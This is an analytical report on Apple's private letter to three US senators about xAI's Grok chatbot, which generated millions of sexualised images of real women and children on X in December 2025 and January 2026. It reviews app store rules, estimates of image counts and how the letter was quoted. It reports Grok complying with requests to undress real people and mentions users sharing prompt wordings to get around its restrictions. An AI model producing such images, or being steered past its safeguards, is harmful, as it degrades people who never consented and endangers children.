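# Apple's letter to US senators on Grok and sexual deepfakes

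## What did Grok do, and why did it become Apple's problem?

In January 2026, three Democratic US senators, Ron Wyden, Ed Markey and Ben Ray Luján, asked Apple to remove the social network X and the chatbot Grok from its App Store. People were using Grok to turn ordinary photographs of women and children into sexual images, which were appearing on X in enormous numbers. Apple answered only in a private letter on 30 January. The letter became known in April, when NBC News obtained a copy and other outlets reported on it, including MacRumors in *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* (2026). Apple did not remove the Grok app, but in a passage that MacTech (2026) reprinted, it told the senators that it had rejected a new version and warned the developer that the app "could be removed from the App Store".

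### Grok, xAI and X

Grok answers questions in text and also makes and edits pictures. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, launched it in 2023 and develops it. In January 2026 xAI also owned X, according to the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). By March both X and xAI were part of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX (Insurance Journal, 2026). By November xAI had become SpaceX Super Intelligence, the name used in the Virginia Attorney General's office's *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX*. So X and Grok had the same owner throughout, but Apple judged the two apps separately.

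MacRumors' *U.S. Senators Ask Apple and Google to Remove X and Grok Apps* describes three places where an iPhone user could reach Grok's image tools. Someone on X could tag the @Grok account in a reply to another person's post, and Grok's response, including any image, would appear publicly in the same thread. Users could also reach the chatbot directly through a Grok tab in the X app or through the standalone Grok app. Grok also has a website, which works in any browser and does not depend on Apple. xAI could tighten the rules in one place without changing the others, as it did in January.

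A sexual deepfake is an AI-made or AI-altered image or video that shows a real person nude or in a sexual way. Nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII) means sexual images of a person made or shared without their consent, and it includes genuine photographs as well as fakes. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026), a study of Grok from Delft University of Technology, examines the overlap between the two, which is sexualised AI depictions of real people produced or shared without consent.

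Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is sexual imagery of children. It is a matter for criminal law, and consent is irrelevant. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British body that works to remove such material, assesses each image against a threshold for criminal classification, as it explains in *Our Methodology and Data Standards*. A researcher's count of "sexualised images of children" may well include a child in a bikini, so it is not a count of CSAM.

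### The wave of December and January

Programs that undress people in photographs had existed for years. People had mostly found them on niche websites or Telegram channels, and using them took some effort or money, according to Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos* (2026). Fontana and colleagues break the older process into four steps: get a tool, find and upload a photograph, generate the fake in private, then post it somewhere else. On X, a user could do all of this with a single reply. The target had often already posted the photograph, the tool was part of the site, and the fake appeared as a public post.

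xAI had some warning. Tyler Johnston, who runs an AI watchdog group called The Midas Project, told Reuters that his group and others had written in August 2025 that xAI's image generator was in effect a nudification tool waiting for someone to misuse it.

The Grok image feature that led to the surge in sexual deepfakes launched on 29 December 2025, according to Holyrood. Two days later Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini, and use of the feature rose sharply. Conger and colleagues found that the @Grok account posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, about 14 times the 311,762 it posted in the previous nine days.

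Users' requests were mostly short and blunt. They asked Grok to remove clothes, replace them with a bikini or something transparent, change a pose, or add props or fluids. Reuters watched the public requests for ten minutes around midday Eastern Time on 2 January and counted 102 attempts to put people into bikinis. Most of the targets were young women. Reuters found that Grok produced everything the user wanted in at least 21 cases and part of it in seven more. Ten minutes is a short sample, and most of the requests disappeared from X within 90 minutes, so later counts based on the remaining posts may be unreliable.

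The people in the pictures were influencers, musicians, actresses and everyday users of X, Conger and colleagues report. The best figures on gender come from Fontana and colleagues, who studied slightly later conversations, from February and March 2026, in which Grok made a sexualised image on request. They found that 80.9% of the targets presented as feminine. They also put private individuals at 22.7% of targets, but that figure is much less reliable because the AI model that assigned people's public roles was right only 52% of the time when they checked it, against 99.5% for gender. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from a European non-profit that investigates algorithms, reports that 83% of those making the requests appeared to be male and that 95% of mentions of @Grok came in replies to other people's posts.

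X made things worse for people who objected. Julie Yukari, a musician in Rio de Janeiro, had posted a New Year's Eve photo of herself in a red dress with her cat. The next day, she saw notifications that strangers were asking Grok to strip her to a bikini. She assumed it would refuse, but near-naked pictures of her were soon circulating. When she protested on X, copycats asked for more explicit ones, she told Reuters. Maddie, a 23-year-old student, reported her altered picture through X's own system and got no reply, according to The Star's *Musk's Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg investigation. When she reported another post by one of the same users, X replied that it had found no violation. The Guardian reported that users were meanwhile coaching one another on how to word their prompts.

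### How many images were there?

Most later accounts repeat an estimate of 3 million sexualised images, which comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit that studies online abuse. The CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok produced on X in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January. It classed 12,995 of them, 65%, as sexualised. Scaled up to all the images, that gives the CCDH's figure of 3,002,712, which The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces. In the same sample, 101 images, about 0.5%, appeared to be sexualised images of children, which scales up to 23,338.

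Sampling error for the larger figure is trivial, well under one percentage point either way. The smaller figure is less certain because it rests on only 101 cases, so sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. That range doesn't account for possible mistakes by people or programs in judging age from synthetic pictures.

The CCDH counted an image as sexualised if it was a photorealistic picture of a person in a sexual position or situation, or in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, or if it showed sexual fluids. A plain beach photo could therefore qualify. The CCDH also did not look at the prompts, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes, so its total mixes altered photographs of real people with images of invented people that Grok made from text descriptions. An AI tool did at least part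 of the sorting. A CCDH spokesperson told South West Londoner that the sample was "manually reviewed", which may mean that people checked the tool's output, but it is unclear how many images they checked.

The New York Times separately arrived at a lower estimate. Conger and colleagues ran 525,000 of the images Grok posted from 1 to 7 January through two AI models, one to find pictures of women and one to judge whether a picture was sexual, and then reviewed a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million over nine days, most likely contained sexualised images of women. They left out men and meant the figure to be conservative, so it does not really conflict with the CCDH's.

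Genevieve Oh, a researcher who tracks deepfakes, counted Grok's images for 24 hours on 5 and 6 January. She found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour, according to The Star, while the other top five sites for such material averaged 79. The Times estimate works out at about 8,300 an hour and the CCDH's at about 11,400, so the three agree fairly well given their different definitions and time windows. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found a similar pattern in 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January, mostly before the peak. Of those images, 53% showed people in minimal attire, and 81% of those people presented as women.

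It seems safe to say that Grok put millions of sexualised images on X. A large share were probably sexual deepfakes of real people who had not agreed, but none of these counts measures how many. A researcher at Trinity College Dublin collected about 500 posts and found that nearly three-quarters were requests for nonconsensual images of real women or minors, The Guardian reported. Those were requests, not finished pictures, so we can't simply multiply three million by three-quarters to get the number of deepfakes. Fontana and colleagues, who could read the requests alongside the results, found that in 1,469 of 1,526 confirmed cases the user referred to the person in the picture as someone other than themselves, which they call only a proxy for missing consent.

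Later accounts have tended to lose these qualifications. The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents, describes all 3 million images as non-consensual. The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot's generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) gives the CCDH's period as eight days instead of 11. Others report the number of images as a number of people. Sherman (2026), in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*, writes of an estimated 3.5 million people "sexualized without consent". The CCDH counted images, and one person can appear in many of them, particularly when users keep requesting edits of the same photo. For comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, once one of the largest forums for this material, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak, or about 11 videos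 per person. Neither the CCDH nor the Times estimated how many people Grok's images showed.

These totals also cover only what the @Grok account posted publicly on X. They leave out whatever people made in the standalone app or on the website, where the results stayed private unless the user shared them. The little evidence available suggests that those images were worse. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), an update from 20 January, reported that the app and website could produce far more explicit pictures than X did, including full nudity and sexual acts. The Internet Watch Foundation found that people had used the standalone app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13, according to Indicator.

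### Where Apple comes in

Apple had no part in making any of this, but it distributed both apps, and most iPhone users can install only what Apple has let into its store. That gave it leverage over xAI that few other companies had. Google, which runs the main store for Android phones, was in a similar position, and the senators wrote to the chief executives of both Apple and Google.

Apple had also published rules that seemed to cover the case. They bar "overtly sexual or pornographic material" (section 1.1.4, according to iDrop News' *The Grok-Apple Standoff*) and let Apple reject apps that are offensive or "just plain creepy". Apple has long defended its control over iPhone software by arguing that its store is safer than direct downloads, and the senators used that argument against it. The press release from Senator Ron Wyden's office, *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to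 Remove X*, described altered pictures of women being abused, humiliated, hurt and killed.

Engadget noted that Apple and Google had removed similar "nudifying" apps from other developers, which raised a question of equal treatment because X and Grok stayed up through the worst of the wave. Twenty-eight women's groups and other advocacy organisations published an open letter calling on Apple and Google to act. Engadget asked both companies for comment several times that month, but neither replied.

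## What did the senators ask Apple to do?

In a letter dated 9 January 2026, Wyden, Markey and Luján asked Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, and Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, to remove X and Grok from their companies' app stores until X had dealt with its breaches of the stores' rules. At the very least, they wanted the apps removed temporarily while the companies investigated. They also asked each company to explain in writing by 23 January how it had evaluated the apps under its existing policies, according to *United States Senators sent letter to Apple and Google*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of technology regulation.

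Removing an app from the App Store stops new downloads there but leaves the app on phones that already have it. Grok's website would also have kept working. Removal would therefore have put commercial pressure on Musk's companies, but it would not have stopped the images by itself.

The senators left Apple and Google to decide when X had done enough, so Apple could have accepted or rejected the changes X had already begun making to Grok as a fix. By the day of the letter, MacRumors reported, X had cut back image generation in replies for people who didn't pay, but paying users still had the tools.

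The senators accused X of knowing what was going on and called its response negligent "at best". Their letter referred to an archive of nearly 100 images of potential CSAM made since August, but the press release from Senator Ron Wyden's office gave a figure of "more than 70" sexualised images of children over the same period.

The requests had no legal force, because three senators cannot order a company to remove an app or answer by a certain date. Senate committees can issue subpoenas, but the Democrats were in the minority and did not control the committees. The senators also asked Apple for an explanation but did not request records, such as its correspondence with xAI, or the dates of its decisions. Apple could therefore answer with a summary in its own words. Without dates, it is hard to tell whether Apple had acted before the letter arrived or because of it.

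### Did the stores' rules require removal?

The senators asked the companies to enforce their own rules, and presented this as a modest request. iDrop News' *Is Apple’s ‘Safe’ App Store a Myth?* reproduces two passages they quoted from Apple's rules. One bars content that is "offensive" or "just plain creepy". The senators argued that nonconsensual sexualised images of women and children must count as that "under any definition", and it is hard to disagree.

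The other passage the senators quoted, on "overtly sexual or pornographic material", fits less well than they suggested. Apple's *App Review Guidelines* (2025), the published rules for apps in its store, define this material as "explicit descriptions or displays of sexual organs or activities" meant to stimulate erotic feelings. The senators quoted the part about erotic feelings but left out the rest of the definition. Under the full definition, a fake picture of a woman in a bikini is probably allowed, however humiliating it is for her, and many of the pictures on X were like this. The rule does ban the full nudity and sexual acts that AI Forensics found in the standalone app's output. It therefore makes a stronger case against the Grok app than against X, where most of the public anger was directed.

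Other rules in the same guidelines would have supported the senators' case better. Apple also bars realistic portrayals of people being killed, maimed, tortured or abused, which matches the senators' description of some of the pictures. Another rule covers mean-spirited content likely to "humiliate, intimidate or harm a targeted individual or group". iDrop News notes that Caroline Haskins, a journalist at Wired, pointed to this rule. It would cover a bikini picture whether or not the picture is explicit.

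Whichever rule applies, Apple kept the decision for itself. Its guidelines say apps "should not" include objectionable content, but Apple does not commit to removing an app that does. It promises to reject apps that go over the line, and defines the line with a Supreme Court justice's remark, "I'll know it when I see it". CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, said the terms gave Apple "wide flexibility". That seems right, since the rules allowed Apple to remove both apps without requiring it to.

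Apple kept this flexibility when it revised the guidelines in June 2026. Under the new wording, an app "may be removed" until its developer shows improvements that bring it into compliance, according to MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* (2026). This is close to what the senators had asked for in January, but removal is still optional.

Google's rule was stricter. Under its *Developer Program Policy*, in force from 1 January 2026, apps that do not prohibit users from creating or sharing content that facilitates child abuse "will be subject to immediate removal". The senators quoted this rule, and it does sound like an obligation, but whether Grok broke it depends on what "prohibit" means. xAI's terms of service already banned the sexualisation of children, so on a literal reading Grok complied even while it was producing the images, but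 it did not comply if a prohibition has to work in practice. The second reading makes more sense for a rule meant to protect children. Google's short summary on its *Child Endangerment* help page also supports that reading, because it bars apps from containing or promoting content that endangers children and warns that failure to comply "will result in immediate removal". However, that summary comes from a later version of the page, where Google warns that the full policy takes precedence.

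The senators also did not cite the most relevant parts of Google's policy. Google lists apps that claim to undress people, even as a prank, and "non-consensual sexual content created via deepfake or similar technology" among its examples of violations. Apple had nothing so specific at the time and added an explicit ban on nudify apps only in October 2026, although Sherman, campaign director at the advocacy group UltraViolet, points out that Apple's existing policies already ruled them out.

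### Would inaction undercut Apple's case for a controlled store?

The senators also argued that if Apple and Google did nothing, they would undermine their own claims "in public and in court" that their app stores are safer than letting people download apps directly. iDrop News read this as a veiled threat that if Apple's closed system is no better than the alternative, perhaps Apple should have to open it up.

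Apple says in the introduction to its guidelines that expert review of every app and scanning for malware make its platforms "the safest for consumers around the world".

One could object that Grok is a poor test of it. If people could download apps directly, they could have gotten Grok too, and nobody could have removed it. A store that fails to remove one bad app is no worse in that respect than no store at all, and it may still be good at keeping out malware.

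But Apple's idea of safety covers more than malware. Its guidelines describe a safe app as one that, among other things, "doesn't contain upsetting or offensive content". In the European Union, developers can distribute iPhone apps outside the App Store, though Apple still puts those apps through a more limited check called notarisation. The only rule on objectionable content in that check is the one about false information and fake features. The bans on sexual material and on humiliating people apply only in the App Store, so they are a large part of what the store offers over a direct download. If Apple doesn't enforce them against a well-known app, it loses some of that advantage. The senators were right about this much, which gives Apple a reason to act but doesn't oblige it to.

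Apple's safety promise also doesn't match the harm, because Apple makes it to the person who installs an app, and the woman in an altered photograph may never have installed Grok. An app can be safe for its user even when that user does terrible things to someone else with it.

### The comparison with immigration apps

Last, the senators argued that Apple and Google could move fast when they wanted to. Under pressure from the Department of Homeland Security, both had removed apps such as ICEBlock and Red Dot, which people used to report sightings of immigration officers. The senators asked for "a similar level of responsiveness" on Grok.

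The senators said the companies had removed those apps "quickly". iDrop News objects that ICEBlock had been in the App Store for at least three months before Apple acted, and suggests that officials may not have realised they could simply ask for its removal. The delay makes "quickly" less convincing but doesn't really weaken the argument, since the senators were comparing how Apple responds to requests. They could have made a stronger argument from Apple's "objectionable content" policy, which Apple used to justify the removals, according to 9to5Mac, an Apple news site. Both of the Apple rules they quoted come under that heading, and Apple could hardly call it too vague to use against Grok after using it to remove whole apps.

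The comparison is awkward for the senators, because they were criticising Apple for giving in to pressure from officials while putting pressure on it themselves. They answered that the immigration apps were lawful and did not create or host harmful content, whereas Grok's images were harmful and probably illegal. That distinction is fair, but it depends on the images themselves. Consistency alone would not be a reason to remove Grok, because Apple could also have been consistent by restoring ICEBlock and keeping Grok.

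Tumblr, another social network, was a closer precedent. Apple removed it from the App Store in 2018 because of child sexual abuse material on the service, and made it clean up before it could return, according to iDrop News. The senators wanted roughly the same for X, and the comparison doesn't depend on anyone's view of immigration enforcement.

### The letter from 28 organisations

Five days after the senators wrote, 28 advocacy organisations sent Cook their own letter, which UltraViolet published as *Coalition of 28 Digital Rights, Child Safety, and Women’s Rights Organizations* (2026). The signatories included the National Organization for Women, Equality Now, the Consumer Federation of America, Fairplay and The Midas Project, which had warned about xAI's image generator the previous August. Some groups with wider political aims also signed, such as MoveOn, Friends of the Earth and #TeslaTakedown.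 The coalition sent a parallel letter to Google, according to CBS News' *Apple, Google face pressure to remove X and Grok*.

The organisations wanted Apple to remove both apps immediately. Unlike the senators, they did not suggest a temporary removal or ask for a written explanation. X had just limited Grok's image tools on X to paying users. The organisations argued that this would do little because X had at least a million paying subscribers and the tools were still available in the Grok app. In their view, X was now making money from the abuse, and so was Apple, although they gave no figure for Apple's share.

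They relied on more of Apple's rules than the senators had. Besides the ban on sexual material, they cited the ban on defamatory content and the requirement that apps obey the law wherever they are available. The legal requirement is useful because it doesn't depend on anyone's judgment of what is creepy. They also cited Apple's rule on user-generated content, which bars apps that people end up using "primarily" for pornography, bullying or the "objectification of real people". Such apps "may be removed without notice".

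"Primarily" is a strict standard. The coalition quoted Genevieve Oh's estimate that 85% of Grok's images were sexualised. If that is right, people were using the image tool on X mainly for sexualised pictures. But X is a general social network and Grok's pictures were only one part of it, so the estimate doesn't show that people were using X mainly for that purpose. There was no public count for the standalone app.

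Neither the senators nor the coalition relied on another part of the same rule, which says that apps with user-generated content "must" have a way to filter objectionable material and a way to report it that gets timely responses. The evidence against X on this point was strong. Grok's filters had let through huge numbers of pictures, and at least one woman who reported hers had heard nothing back. This would have made a good case for ordering X to fix its moderation, but a weaker one for demanding immediate removal.

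Some of the coalition's evidence was shaky. Alongside Oh's hourly count, the organisations cited an estimate of roughly one image a minute from Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-made content. That is less than a hundredth of Oh's rate. CBS News dates the Copyleaks analysis to December, so it probably covers an earlier period when Grok was making fewer of these images. The coalition also quoted an apology that Grok had generated for a sexualised picture of two young girls, and put the word "admitting" in quotation marks. That caution was sensible. A chatbot will write an apology if asked, so the text is not evidence of what happened.

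### What Apple and Google said

Apple said nothing of substance in public throughout January, and both X and Grok stayed in its App Store. Reuters reported in *Democratic senators demand Apple, Google take X and Grok off app stores* (2026) that neither Apple nor Google immediately answered its questions about the senators' letter. They also did not immediately answer when CBS News asked about the coalition's letter. Looking back in April, MacRumors wrote that Apple had not commented publicly on the controversy at the time.

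Apple replied privately on 30 January, a week after the senators' deadline, according to The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store*.

It is unclear whether Google replied. The April coverage of Apple's letter in MacRumors, The Next Web and 9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly threatened to remove Grok from the App Store* mentions no answer from Google. Neither does Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Markey, Lujan Question Tech Companies Over Proliferation of ‘Nudify’ Apps* (2026), which announced that the senators had written to both companies again in November. Google may still have replied, since Apple's own reply did not become public until April and Google does answer letters of this kind. Google (2025) took about six weeks to reply to Wyden and three other senators about Donald Trump's lawsuit against YouTube, and that reply is on a Senate website.

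## What does Apple's letter say, and how do we know?

There seems to be no full public copy of Apple's reply of 30 January. In April, iDrop News wrote that Apple, Google and the senators had not shared any response to the January request. In November, Senator Ron Wyden announced that the senators were writing to the companies again, and his announcement linked to the new letters but not to Apple's earlier reply. The public knows about that reply from an NBC News report in mid-April, about eleven weeks after Apple replied.

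NBC's story is behind a paywall, so many people will have read about the letter in other outlets, which don't say who gave NBC the copy. NBC probably didn't publish the whole letter, although *Grok allegedly close to App Store expulsion*, from the German technology site heise, says it published the letter. Other outlets all quote from the same few sentences, which would be odd if they had the full text.

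9to5Mac reprints the three sentences together, 80 words in all. Apple first told the senators that it had reviewed "the next submissions made by the developers" and decided that X had "substantially resolved its violations" but Grok "remained out of compliance". It had therefore rejected the Grok submission and told the developer to make more changes, "or the app could be removed from the App Store". In the last sentence, Apple wrote that after "further engagement" and more changes, it had decided that Grok "had substantially improved" and approved it. 9to5Mac marks a cut before that sentence, so Apple may have given dates or details that nobody has reprinted.

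*Apple Threatened to Drop Elon Musk’s Grok From App Store*, Leeman's article for the news site Mediaite, quotes the same three sentences with one extra comma. The outlets copied the text carefully, but they all relied on NBC, so the match doesn't independently confirm it. However, Apple and three Senate offices should have the original letter and could easily have objected to a misquotation. There is no sign that any did.

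### The order of events

A submission is a new version of an app that a developer sends to Apple for approval. When Apple rejects one, the version already in the store stays there, so people could still download Grok throughout the events below.

| What happened | How we know |
|---|---|
| Apple received complaints, saw news coverage and contacted the teams behind X and Grok | NBC's summary of the letter |
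| Apple found both apps in breach of its rules | NBC's summary, and Apple's own words imply it |
| Apple told the developers to draw up a plan for better content moderation | NBC's summary |
| xAI submitted an updated Grok app, and Apple rejected it | NBC's summary |
| The developers submitted new versions of both apps, and Apple decided that X had "substantially resolved its violations" | Apple's own words |
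| Apple rejected the new Grok version and warned that the app "could be removed" | Apple's own words |
| xAI made more changes, and Apple approved Grok as "substantially improved" | Apple's own words |

Apple's own words have been published only for the second half of this account. The first half comes from NBC's summary, as reported by other outlets. NBC had the letter and no obvious reason to get it wrong, but nobody else can check how Apple phrased those parts.

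It is also unclear when Apple decided that the apps broke its rules. The Next Web writes that Apple found the breaches when it reviewed xAI's submissions, then contacted the developers and demanded a plan. 9to5Mac starts with the complaints and news coverage and doesn't mention any earlier submissions. If The Next Web is right, Apple may have first judged the apps by reviewing ordinary updates from xAI; if not, it may have looked at the versions people were already using.

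The dates of the individual steps are missing, but everything in the table happened within about a month. Grok's image feature launched on 29 December, and Apple described the final approval in the past tense on 30 January. Apple may have missed the senators' 23 January deadline because it was waiting for an approval to report, but this is only a guess, since large companies are often late with letters.

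We also can't tell whether Apple contacted the developers before the senators wrote on 9 January. According to NBC's summary, which doesn't mention the senators, complaints and news coverage prompted Apple to act. Apple may have moved first, or it may have preferred to describe its actions as its own idea. NBC's description fits either case, because the senators' letter was itself a complaint and got plenty of news coverage.

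### Did Apple reject Grok once or twice?

The outlets disagree about how many Grok updates Apple rejected. 9to5Mac clearly describes two rejections. The body of The Next Web's article also says that Apple rejected a first update, then rejected a revised one and threatened removal, but its subheading says that "only a second submission passed", which leaves room for only one rejection. MacRumors describes a single rejection, with the removal warning attached to it. So does Kanchwala (2026), in *Apple Accuses Elon Musk's X App Of 'Still' Making Non-Consensual Deepfakes*, although the summary at the top of that article refers to rejected "updates", plural.

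Two rejections seem more likely than one. Apple wrote that it had reviewed "the next submissions", which suggests there had been earlier ones, though it could have meant the next submissions after it contacted the developers. 9to5Mac and The Next Web also both describe a failed Grok update followed by new versions of both apps. A journalist shortening NBC's story could easily merge two rejections into one, but it is harder to see how two journalists would each add a rejection that NBC hadn't reported.

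The number of rejections affects how patient Apple looks. If there were two, xAI had already failed once when Apple issued the only removal warning in its published words. If there was one, Apple threatened removal the first time xAI's changes fell short.

heise puts the threat earlier still. In its account, Apple gave both companies an ultimatum, under which they could stay in the store only if they carried out a package of moderation measures. Apple may have said something like that at the start, but the published sentences don't show it. They contain a single warning, about Grok alone, and Apple gave it after a submission had failed.

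### Which words are Apple's?

The most quoted phrase in the coverage, that xAI's "changes didn't go far enough", probably isn't Apple's. 9to5Mac puts it in quotation marks but credits it to NBC's report. MacRumors presents it as Apple's explanation for the rejection, "according to the letter". The Next Web reports that Apple said it to the developer, which would make it a quotation from a private message to xAI.

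9to5Mac's attribution fits the style better. The sentences that are certainly from the letter are stiff, with phrases such as "additional changes to remedy the violation", and a company writing in that tone would probably not use "didn't". NBC may still have summarised Apple's meaning fairly, but the exact words are not reliable as a quotation from Apple.

The same thing happened to NBC's account of how Apple got involved. iDrop News quotes Apple as telling the senators that it had contacted the teams "after it received complaints and saw news coverage of the scandal". 9to5Mac attributes the same words to NBC's report. They read like a journalist's words, since Apple would be unlikely to call the affair a "scandal" or refer to itself as "it" in an official letter. iDrop News also quotes the demand for a plan "to improve content moderation" as if Apple had written it, so the exact wording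 of that demand is unknown too.

Leeman also quotes Apple as describing the result as "improved software", a phrase the other outlets don't quote. It could come from another part of the letter, or be a loose version of "substantially improved". Leeman attributes Apple's sentences about Grok to "follow-up messages", and a subheading in iDrop News refers to "private letters", but only one letter has come to light. Apple's messages to xAI are still private, and we have only Apple's later description of them to the senators.

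Some reports also made the threat sound stronger than it was in Apple's letter. Apple wrote that Grok "could" be removed. NBC wrote in its opening sentence, which Social Media Today quotes, that Apple had "privately" threatened to remove the app, which is a fair summary. MacRumors then wrote that Apple had warned it "would" remove Grok unless xAI stopped the deepfakes. Social Media Today concluded that Musk's boundary-pushing had "almost" got Grok banned, and heise wrote that the app had come close to expulsion. The published sentences of the letter don't support the claim that Grok was nearly removed, because they contain no deadline and don't show whether anyone at Apple had prepared to carry out the threat.

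### What other outlets added

Some claims in the coverage go beyond the letter's published sentences. MacRumors called Apple the "instigator" of the changes to Grok. 9to5Mac and The Next Web wrote only that the letter helps explain the confusing series of restrictions that xAI announced in January. Those included limiting image tools to paying users, restricting edits to photos of real people and blocking some image generation in certain countries. Apple's pressure may well have played a part, but the senators, the advocacy groups and the press were pressing Musk's companies at the same time, and without the dates of Apple's rejections we can't match them to particular changes.

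heise reported that xAI had promised Apple restrictions on image editing and stronger access controls. Asma, in *Apple warned xAI to fix Grok deepfakes or risk App Store removal*, gave a list of measures that included stricter limits on image generation, better prompt filtering and more monitoring. None of this is in the sentences that Apple is known to have written. NBC may have found some of it in the rest of the letter, but there is another possible source for Asma's list. After NBC's story came out, X issued a statement that mentioned prompt filters and continuous monitoring, and a writer could have read those measures back into the events of January.

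Asma also wrote that Apple approved Grok after deciding that the changes "addressed the violations", and Leeman wrote that Grok ended up "in compliance". Apple's wording was weaker. It told the senators that X had "substantially resolved its violations", but that Grok had "substantially improved", which an app can do while still breaking the rules. Apple may have varied its wording for no particular reason, and approval normally implies that an app is acceptable. But in the sentences we have, Apple never states that Grok complied with its rules.

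Kanchwala's headline is the most misleading. It says Apple accused the X app of "still" making nonconsensual deepfakes, which makes a January letter look like a new accusation in April. It also names the wrong app, since Apple had been more satisfied with X. The article itself is much closer to what Apple wrote.

### What is missing from the published passages

The senators had asked Apple to explain how it evaluated the two apps under its policies. In the sentences we have, Apple states its conclusions but says almost nothing about how it reached them.

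Apple doesn't identify the rules it applied. The Next Web mentions the ban on "offensive, insensitive, upsetting" content, but that phrase comes from Apple's public guidelines and may not be in the letter. Kanchwala refers to overtly sexual material and harmful content without quoting Apple. The choice of rule matters because if Apple applied only its ban on sexual material, xAI could have complied by blocking nudity while still allowing the bikini pictures.

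The contents of the moderation plan are also missing, and xAI may never have produced one. According to NBC's summary, Apple required a plan and xAI then submitted an updated app. xAI may have included a plan with the update, or Apple may have accepted the update instead of a plan.

We also don't know whether or how Apple tested Grok. Its staff may have tried to get each new version to undress people in photographs, or they may have relied on xAI's description of its new safeguards. If they ran tests, the results would depend on how many prompts they tried, how inventive the prompts were and whether they used a paid account. Users had been sharing ways to get around Grok's restrictions since early January, so a few blunt requests would not have tested the safeguards adequately.

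It is hard to tell what Apple meant by "substantially" without knowing the tests. It could have meant that Grok refused nearly every request to undress someone, or only that it refused far more than before. Grok had been producing thousands of these images an hour, so even a 90% reduction would have left hundreds an hour.

It is also puzzling that Apple passed X but rejected Grok, because people could use Grok's image tools in both apps. xAI may have tightened the rules on X first. AI Forensics saw the standalone app making more explicit pictures than X, and if Apple's reviewers saw the same gap, that could explain the different verdicts. This explanation fits the published sentences, but Apple doesn't give a reason in them.

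The outlets that repeated NBC's story don't name the person who signed the letter or whoever decided to approve Grok. An ordinary reviewer or a senior executive could have approved it. The outlets also don't report whether Apple answered the senators' comparison with ICEBlock.

### How far can we trust Apple's account?

Apple had good reasons to make itself look active. Senator Ron Wyden's office had published the senators' warning that doing nothing would "make a mockery" of the companies' moderation practices, and Apple had left both apps in its store without commenting publicly. It needed to show that it had acted privately, and an account of finding violations, rejecting inadequate fixes and threatening removal did this well. heise also read the letter as an attempt to counter the impression that Apple had stayed inactive.

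Apple also had to consider a lawsuit that Musk's companies X and xAI had filed against it and OpenAI in 2025, claiming that Apple favoured OpenAI's ChatGPT over rival chatbots. The companies also alleged that Apple had "dragged out" its reviews of competitors' apps, according to TechRepublic's *Musk’s X and xAI Sue Apple and OpenAI, Alleging They Suppressed Grok*. heise's *Competition at the top of the charts* reports that Apple asked the court to dismiss the case, calling it "speculation upon speculation".

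The case was still going when Apple wrote to the senators, and Musk's companies could have used a letter about rejecting Grok as evidence that Apple was holding up a competitor. Apple therefore had a reason to tie each decision to a breach of its rules, which it did, and to avoid sounding eager to punish Grok. That might explain some of the careful wording, such as "could be removed", though Apple's lawyers may write that way anyway.

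The lawsuit also makes it less likely that Apple invented anything. xAI knew which versions of Grok Apple had rejected and what reasons it had given. Since xAI was already in court against Apple, it could have exposed a made-up rejection. Apple therefore probably did reject Grok at least once, warn that it could remove the app and later approve a new version. Apple's judgments that X had "substantially resolved" its problems and that Grok had "substantially improved" deserve less trust. They are vague enough to be hard to disprove, and Apple was defending its decision to keep both apps in the store.

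NBC's choice of quotations could also affect our impression of the letter. Journalists tend to quote the most dramatic parts of a document, and a private threat to one of Musk's companies was the obvious story. The rest of the letter may be duller, or it may contain explanations missing from the published sentences.

X and xAI dropped their claims against Apple in September 2026 but continued their case against OpenAI (Katz, 2026, *Elon Musk’s X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims*). The parties disclosed no terms (Constantin, 2026, *xAI dismisses its Apple claims, with no terms disclosed*). It is unclear whether the dispute over Grok's deepfakes was related to the decision to drop the claims.

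### What the parties said afterwards

After NBC published its story, X posted a statement on its own site saying that it strictly prohibited users from making "non-consensual explicit deepfakes" and from using its tools to undress real people. The statement also listed xAI's safeguards. The Next Web attributes part of the statement to xAI and says that xAI gave it to NBC.

X didn't mention Apple in the statement, so it neither confirmed nor denied that Apple had rejected Grok or threatened to remove it. This weakly supports Apple's account, since X had an obvious chance to object. The ban on "explicit" deepfakes may not cover bikini pictures.

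Apple doesn't appear to have commented publicly on the letter after it came out. It responded more openly in November, when the same three senators wrote to it about nudify apps in general. The next day, MacDailyNews' *Apple responds to U.S. senators over ‘nudify’ apps on the App Store* (2026) reported that Apple had disputed their claims.

The senators don't appear to have said publicly whether Apple's answer satisfied them. In their November announcement, they noted that they had raised concerns about X and Grok "remaining available", but they didn't mention Apple's reply, the rejections or the threat. In their new letters, they questioned whether Apple and Google could "monitor apps after approval", because some developers were adding nudification tools after their apps had passed review. The same question applies to Grok, because Apple's published account ends with an approval and doesn't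 cover whether Apple kept checking the app afterwards.

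## How does App Store review work, and which powers did Apple use?

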